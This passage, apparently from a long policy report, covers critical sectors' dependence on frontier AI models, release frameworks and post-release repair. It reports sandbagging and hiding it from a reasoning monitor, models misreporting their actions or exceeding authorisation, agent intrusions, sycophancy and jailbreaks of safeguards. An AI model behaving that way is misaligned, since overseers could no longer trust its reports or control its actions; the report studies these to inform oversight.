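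Whether a developer should be designated a critical supplier depends largely on how easily its customers could leave. A bank that can switch models in an afternoon does not critically depend on any one developer, but a bank that has spent a year testing one model for fraud checks probably does. Designation would do little about wrong answers, at least in the UK, where the regime covers only the resilience of a supplier's services. A model that ran without interruption could meet that standard even if it misread the same payslips at every bank.

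### When a validated model changes in a hospital

Hospitals and clinics use general-purpose models to draft letters, summarise patients' records and turn recorded consultations into notes. Some doctors also ask the models about diagnoses and treatments. A hospital often gets the model as part of another company's record-keeping software, so it may depend on a developer with which it has no contract.

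Medical regulators are used to products that stay the same after approval, but the US Food and Drug Administration has made some room for AI that changes. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, the maker of a medical device can submit a plan that describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what harm they might do. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits a company that controls its own model, but a company that builds on a hosted model can't describe changes that the model's developer hasn't announced. Software that only handles paperwork often falls outside these rules.

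In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within days. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) recounts that OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and admitted that it had no specific test for excessive agreeableness before release. A hospital using the model to draft replies to patients might have seen nothing wrong at first, because the replies would have been fluent and polite. But if a patient wrote that they felt better and planned to stop their tablets, the model might have encouraged them to stop.

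A hospital can look for such changes by running the new version on stored cases. But as with a search for jailbreaks, finding nothing doesn't rule out a serious problem. If 300 independent cases produce no dangerous errors, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate of such errors is below about 1%, which at 1,000 messages a day still allows up to ten dangerous replies. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases, and a doctor would have to check them. It makes sense to concentrate on cases where an error would do most harm, such as changes in medication, and to keep requiring a clinician to approve those replies after the test.

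Health systems also face risks from models they never bought, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026.

### Power, water and industrial control

Utilities can use a language model to search manuals, summarise alarms or plan maintenance. It is much riskier to connect one to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. In December 2025, cyber security agencies in the US, Australia and several partner countries published joint principles for using AI in these systems. The agencies advise operators to keep people in charge, design systems to fail safely, and avoid letting language models make safety decisions.

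The main reason not to let a language model run a control system is that the system has to react predictably. If the pressure in a boiler passes a set limit, a valve should open every time. A language model might recommend opening it in 999 cases out of 1,000 and give a plausible reason not to in the last. Payment systems have a similar problem. The Bank of England cites an International Monetary Fund analysis of the tension between probabilistic AI and infrastructure that needs a definite result. A utility can get much of the benefit of a model by having it explain alarms to an engineer while a simple fixed rule controls the valve.

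AI can also threaten industrial systems from outside. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where they must complete a long attack. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed by then.

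That result was soon out of date. By July 2026 recent models had completed both of AISI's harder ranges, according to the Bank of England. The Bank does not name the ranges, but Cooling Tower was presumably one of them. AISI's tests had no staff defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could reliably attack a working power station. It is stronger evidence of the risk to a small utility with old equipment and nobody watching the network at night.

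### Government and defence

Governments buy from the same few developers as everyone else. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Soon afterwards, civilian agencies could get ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar or less for the first year. Low introductory prices encourage agencies to build their work around a product before they know its later price and terms.

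In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. The department also moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic went to court in March, and some early rulings were in its favour while others were against it.

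Some cooperation continued despite the dispute, and by October Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing applicants for Anthropic's least restricted cyber access. But a department that had built Claude into its work had to plan for a replacement within months, even though the model had not malfunctioned. Customers can lose a working service because they and the supplier disagree about its use.

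Buying from several suppliers is one defence. prue points to the US military's rule for computer chips from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required that at least two plants could make critical components. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because two plants could make a chip to the same specification, while two language models given the same instructions behave differently. A defence agency would have to test the second model separately and keep its staff familiar with it.

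In a scenario that the same essay's author calls "somewhat absurd", several governments' models all mistake a military exercise for preparations for war, and officials trust them too readily. The scenario still illustrates why an agency that wants a second opinion should get one from a person or a different kind of evidence, as well as from another model.

### Outages since 2025

Outages are easier to document than errors because everyone notices them. The durations below are approximate.

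| Date | What failed | Duration | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI's service, after a routine update cut many of its servers off from the network | More than 10 hours | Errors and delays in ChatGPT and in customers' products |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon Web Services, in one US region | 15 hours | Disruption to AI services, UK banks and the UK tax authority |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | 6 hours, with the worst over in about 3 | ChatGPT, Claude and many other sites unavailable to some users |

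Only the first of these began at a model developer. The Cloudflare outage is the most instructive for choosing a backup, because a company that kept Claude in reserve for ChatGPT could have lost both at once. According to Cloudflare, a data file for the classifier it uses to detect automated visitors grew too large and crashed the software that read it.

None of the three lasted a full day, so an organisation that can work by hand for a day or two would have got through all of them. A withdrawal like the one federal agencies faced, however, calls for a different plan.

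### Attacks on the same sectors

Organisations that depend on models also have to defend themselves against attackers who use them. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Unlike the Bank's scenarios, these warnings describe real attacks, but they don't establish how much damage the attacks did.

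Models also help defenders, but they create more work for them. The Bank of England reports that by late May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them to maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, then write a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that UK regulators warned in November that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, which leaves firms less time to do this work.

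Faster repairs can themselves cause outages. Suppose each update has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping an important service. A bank that installs 20 updates a month has about a 2% chance of at least one such failure. If the number rises to 400, the chance is

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%

A bank could reduce the risk of a faulty update by testing each one more carefully, but testing gives attackers more time to exploit the unpatched flaw. The Bank of England expects more errors and disruption from patching in all three of its scenarios, including the mildest. Small firms will probably find patching hardest because they have fewer specialists. Many rely on a supplier to patch their systems, which saves work but exposes them to the supplier's mistakes.

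### What a deployer can do

A deployer can start by listing where it uses models, including those inside other companies' software. According to the FCA, UK authorities told financial firms in May 2026 that they should be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside applications and services connected to their networks. The deployer can then decide how long it could manage without the model in each use, which might be a week for a marketing department and perhaps ten minutes for a fraud team.

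Working by hand is the most dependable fallback if enough people still know how. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help staff send 600 letters a day, and the model stops for two days. Each letter takes a staff member two minutes with the model and ten without it, and each person works 7.5 hours a day.

| | Eight staff kept | Staff cut to three |
|---|---|---|
| Letters written by hand per day | 360 | 135 |
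| Backlog after two days | 480 | 930 |
| Time to clear it once the model returns | Less than half a day | More than 12 days |

Three people are enough while the model works, and employing only three would save five salaries, but they would have almost no spare time to catch up after an outage. The hospital could keep five people instead of three, or train staff from other departments and have them write letters by hand one morning a month. It should also decide in advance which letters go first.

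For services that can't wait for people to step in, the Bank of England raises the possibility of a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service. At a bank, older rule-based software could approve small card payments and hold the rest. A backup model can do more, as long as it doesn't rely on the same cloud or network company as the main model.

Model changes need the same care as outages. If the developer offers a fixed version of a model, the deployer can keep using it while testing the next version on stored cases, then move a small share of its work to the new version and compare results. The deployer can't postpone the change indefinitely, because developers retire old versions. It may also have no control over changes to the developer's classifiers, which is another reason to keep rerunning old cases.

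A deployer can ask for contract terms that require several months' notice before a version is retired, prompt notice of incidents and changes to safeguards, and a right to export its data in a usable form. A large bank may get all of these terms, while a small clinic will probably have to accept standard ones, though it could instead choose a software supplier that has negotiated the stronger terms. A developer that has to withdraw a model urgently for safety or legal reasons may be unable to give any notice. In its draft practices for adopting AI, as Linklaters summarises them, the FSB asks financial firms to manage concentration among suppliers and plan for business continuity, but it does not intend the practices as an international standard.

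Agents make recovery harder because they can stop in the middle of a task. If a payments agent fails after sending 40 of 100 transfers, a clerk who starts again from the beginning will pay 40 suppliers twice. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. A firm therefore needs to record each completed action outside the agent's own system and have staff who have practised taking over from the agent.

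## The decision to release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge its abilities and its safeguards together. Safeguards that an expert can break in a few hours may be good enough for a model that could do little damage, but far too weak for one that could help somebody attack a power grid. The largest companies have published frameworks for making this judgment. The frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards.

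### From the first test to the published report

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level would make an existing route to severe harm much easier, while one at the Critical level would open an unprecedented route. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at both levels need adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development, because a thief or the model itself could do harm before the public gets access.

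A release under this framework goes roughly as follows.

1. Staff test what the model can do, using a version that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide its abilities.
2. They compare the scores with levels chosen beforehand and write a Capabilities Report.
3. If the model may have reached a threshold, they list the ways it could cause severe harm and choose safeguards against each.
4. They test those safeguards and describe the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
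5. Outside specialists may test the model's abilities or its safeguards.
6. Employees begin to use the model in their own work.
7. An internal committee makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.
8. The company publishes an account of the tests and its reasoning.

The steps can overlap. OpenAI arranges outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. OpenAI has tightened the employee-use step since the Hugging Face incident. A model like GPT-6 Astra must now pass an alignment test before employees can use it as a coding agent, and only some employees get it at first.

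### How a score becomes a decision about a threshold

The tests usually measure a skill related to the dangerous ability, such as solving problems in a laboratory, because nobody can ask a model to help build a real weapon and see whether it works. The table shows the four tests that OpenAI used to decide whether Astra had reached the High level in biology. The company based the required scores on the performance of human experts.

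| What the test measures | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

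In the third test, Astra was well below the required score until OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. This is the cautious choice because a model that refuses may know the answer. With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

Astra scored below the thresholds for the Critical level in biology on all four tests. It came closest on predicting how well altered viral shells would package, where it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, and fell much further short on the other three. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds for the three newest tests are hard to set. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so they are best treated as rough guides.

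Capability tests are also reliable only if the model tries its best. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. Its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it does this on its own. The finding matters little for cybersecurity, because Astra scored high enough to reach the top threshold anyway. It matters more for biology and self-improvement, where Astra does not need stricter safeguards because its scores were low.

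### Who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends whether to release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and the board's safety committee can review decisions and require reports.

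Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework, and this report uses the September 2025 version.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of the thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
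| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, most of whose members an independent trust can appoint | No separate body named |

In all three cases, the company that expects to earn money from a release also decides whether the release is safe, and none of the frameworks gives an outsider a veto.

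The companies can also change their own rules. When Anthropic rewrote its rules, it dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, and put more weight on regular public reports about risk. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

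### How Astra reached the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before. No earlier OpenAI model had got past High. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

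- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. "Hardened" software has extra defences against attack.

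The best evidence for the first condition comes from two experiments OpenAI ran in its own laboratory. It gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, its core program. Astra also had standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the official version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. Starting with an ordinary user's rights, it also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

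Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known browser flaws, is weaker evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

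One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. The security company Irregular tested the models on a wider range, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's targets, time limits and computing budget may have differed from OpenAI's, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

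The public evidence for the second condition is weaker. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. This shows that it can carry out a long attack, but not that its strategies were new or that the targets were hardened. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the wording of the first condition. Meeting one condition is enough for a Critical rating, which is also the cautious choice when the evidence is mixed.

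### What 27 days allowed

OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement.

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, it slowed down and paused the internal work that did not meet its new security rules, while other work on Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

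On a strict reading, the framework required more than OpenAI did. OpenAI could answer that the halt applies only to a model confirmed to be at the Critical level, and that by 1 September it had worked out which safeguards Astra needed. Its announcement that day lists those safeguards and concludes that they are sufficient. The announcement does not include the general standard that OpenAI seemed to promise in the framework, one that the next model could fail.

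According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and began monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the model. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer.

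Much of this extended existing systems. The classifiers that read Astra's internal activity came from GPT-5.6, and the monitor for customers' agents was based on one that OpenAI used internally. This reuse makes the short schedule more plausible, but it doesn't add time for testing. If five outside experts had attacked the finished safeguards for eight hours on each of the 18 working days between the two dates, they would have spent 720 hours. Even if they had found nothing, that result would be compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 240 hours of searching, by the same reasoning as for Fable 5's bug bounty. Real testers had less time than this with the final version, since OpenAI was still changing it.

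### What outsiders could check

Several outside groups tested Astra before its public release. Irregular measured its hacking ability, SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology and its refusals, and four private firms tried to jailbreak it. AISI studied whether a monitor could rely on Astra's written reasoning.

AISI found that Astra was better than Sol at two things that could help a model hide what it is doing from a monitor that reads its reasoning. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems rated at about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol. It also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, so it could not determine whether Astra would get past a monitor in practice.

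Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked its conclusion that the safeguards together were sufficient. The published system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that could help attackers. OpenAI had a sensible reason to withhold those details, but the public can't follow the whole argument without them. OpenAI also published the card on the day of the release, so an outside expert who spotted a mistake in it could not have objected beforehand.

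There was also some doubt about who inside OpenAI was doing this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### From test results to "safe enough"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no number to this phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Test results do not settle the matter either, because the 91.5% of jailbreak attempts that Astra refuses does not show how many real-world attacks will succeed because Astra exists.

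A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) works through one for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer first has red-teamers attack the safeguards and records how much effort a successful attack takes. It then uses a model of how would-be attackers behave to estimate how many of them the extra effort would deter. From this it estimates the added risk, which it compares with a limit it has set. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, and if a newly discovered jailbreak raises the risk, it has to bring the risk back down.

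Suppose, for illustration, that people make 200 serious attempts a year at some kind of attack. The success rate is 0.1% without the model, 0.5% with an unprotected model, and 0.15% with a protected one.

extra successes per year = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

unprotected: 200 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.8

with safeguards: 200 × (0.0015 − 0.001) = 0.1

The unprotected model would cause an extra successful attack about every 15 months, and the protected one about every ten years, so the safeguards remove seven-eighths of the added risk. But modest changes to the inputs change these results a lot.

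| Change to the protected case | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 |
| A leaked jailbreak removes all protection for two months | 0.22 |
| The model tempts more people to try, raising attempts to 300 | 0.25 |
| The success rate with safeguards is 0.3% instead of 0.15% | 0.4 |
| There were always 2,000 attempts a year, not 200 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the protected model does more damage than the unprotected one did in the original example.

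Most of these inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many people attempt such attacks, since those who give up early leave no trace. The success rate without the model is equally uncertain because successes are so rare. Researchers can test the unprotected model by giving volunteers a harmless version of the task and letting only some of them use the model. This could show that the model makes people five times as likely to succeed at that task, but not whether their chances in a real attack rise from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 0.001% to 0.005%. Even the 0.15%, which draws on red-teaming, is partly a guess, because it also depends on how many attackers would give up after ten hours of failure, which a red-team test can't measure.

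Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, a company would still have to decide whether to release the model. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, 0.1 extra attacks a year would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year. The company would have to explain why the model's benefits justified that, or why the estimate was too high. Writing a safety case is useful mainly because it forces the company to state such numbers, which critics can then dispute individually.

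In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says it is working towards having a safety case, a structured safety document, in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It doubts that these documents can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new ways.

### Decisions to hold a model back

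The same day, OpenAI announced it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

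吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It did not always describe accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by trying to use outside tools or services. These were problems with the model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI's thresholds measure how dangerous a model's abilities are. A framework that looked only at capability would have missed them. The Chinese business news outlet that published the article had reported a day earlier that OpenAI was again pausing training of its most advanced model.

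Anthropic made a similar decision in November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which it had found did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The pause is to last six weeks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend it in January if progress is too slow.

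These delays are good evidence that safety tests can stop a release, at least for a time, even when the company loses money by waiting, but weaker evidence that the tests would stop a release whenever they should. The public hears when a company holds a model back, but seldom when a company considers doing so and narrowly decides to release. A company can also end its pause whenever it likes, and a rival's new model gives it a reason to do so.

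In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good examples can counter this pressure, because when recruits choose a company for its responsible practices, competitors start to copy them. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the effect on recruitment is real but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, getting other companies to match those standards would not make a release safe.

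### Reviews from outside and from within

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

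This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, each more capable model weakens the argument, and Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards to reach the same conclusion again. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

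Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company and see much of what its employees see, are meant to reduce this gap. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Such evaluators could notice a worrying result weeks before a release, in time for the company to act on it, and could ask about tests that the company had not planned to publish. But Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to release a model. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may also hesitate to criticise it sharply, although METR's review suggests that this hasn't happened so far.

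Some of the harshest criticism has come from former employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. That was a personal estimate, and it does not address Coxon's criticism of the companies' conduct.

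By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim about slowing down. Robinson's criticism is harder for outsiders to assess, but he knew how the published reports compared with the internal evidence.

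### No threshold for dependence

None of the three companies' frameworks sets a threshold for how many organisations, in how many sectors, would be disrupted if a model failed or became unavailable. OpenAI does consider harm that spreads, and its scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems and a break-in that costs the international financial system billions of dollars. But each scenario involves an attack, either by somebody or by the model itself, so an outage or a shared error is not covered.

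The omission follows from how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. Its Preparedness Framework covers risks that come from a model's abilities, but a thousand clinics depend on a model because it is cheap and convenient. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements. The subjects OpenAI lists for it include cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are also risks that come from a model's abilities.

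A developer could add such a test without much new science. Before replacing or withdrawing a model, it could ask its largest customers which services would stop, how quickly, and whether they had tried working without the model. At present, a cheap booking model could pass every capability test in these frameworks without anyone asking what would happen to the clinics if it stopped.

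## After release: monitoring, repair and withdrawal

Once a model is public, far more people use it than tested it, and some of them find faults that the testers missed. The damage depends partly on how long a fault goes unrepaired. If people use a leaked jailbreak 40 times a day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and two more to repair the safeguard, they will have used it 480 times before the repair.

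harmful uses = 40 × (10 + 2) = 480

Halving the time to repair would prevent 40 of these uses, and halving the time to notice would prevent 200. In several of the 2026 incidents, developers took much longer to notice a problem than to fix it.

### Searching past traffic

Anthropic keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, which can reveal attacks spread over many requests. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that storing this traffic hurts the company with customers. Thirty days is also fairly short. If a jailbreak is discovered 45 days after its first use, the records from the first 15 days are gone.

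Some customers can't accept any storage of their traffic. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention. Without stored records, the developer presumably can't check earlier traffic when someone reports a new attack technique.

Developers need to search their own records too. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice its agent's break-in at Hugging Face for a week. By then the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported the first three intrusions by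 Claude models and urged other companies to search their records in the same way.

When a search finds deliberate misuse, the developer can close the account. This works best where it is hard to open another, as in the trusted-access programmes. Someone banned from an ordinary account may return within minutes under another name. Because most automated flags are wrong, staff need to look at a pattern of requests before banning anyone.

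### Repairing a safeguard and checking the repair

Outsiders find many of the faults in released models. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

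People outside government need somewhere to report what they find, and preferably an incentive to do so. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through its bounty programmes, but its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid. The newer programme is unusually open, however. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding once the timing is agreed, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. An unpaid programme will attract researchers who want credit, but probably not people who could sell the jailbreak instead.

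After confirming a report, the developer usually retrains a classifier on the new technique and variations of it. The new version may catch the latest attack but miss an older one that its predecessor blocked, so the developer should rerun its whole collection of past attacks, along with a set of harmless requests, after every change. OpenAI did something similar before returning a model whose agents work for long periods to internal use. It replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. However, the test covered only a small set of known failures.

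### Rolling back a version

Sometimes the quickest repair is to restore the previous version. OpenAI did this after its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 made the model overly agreeable. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before release that the model's manner was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and the company went ahead. Users noticed the problem within days.

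A developer can roll back a model only if it has kept the old version ready to run at full scale. Rolling back also brings back any faults the old version had, and it doesn't help if the old version shares the fault that prompted the rollback.

### Nineteen days in June

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a much larger withdrawal, and Anthropic didn't choose it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies also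 called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. An export-control order followed at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It barred all foreign nationals from access, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

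Anthropic's staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5, which had been available for less than four days before it was withdrawn, returned on 1 July after almost nineteen days.

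### What the two sides say

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act on Friday and that Anthropic argued the jailbreak was minor. They disagree about whether the company refused to help. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly". A senior official told Politico that the order came after officials spent hours "begging them" to cooperate, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

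They also disagree about the release itself. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replies that the government had explicitly approved the release. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Amazon would not confirm the testing and said only that governments often ask its advice on security.

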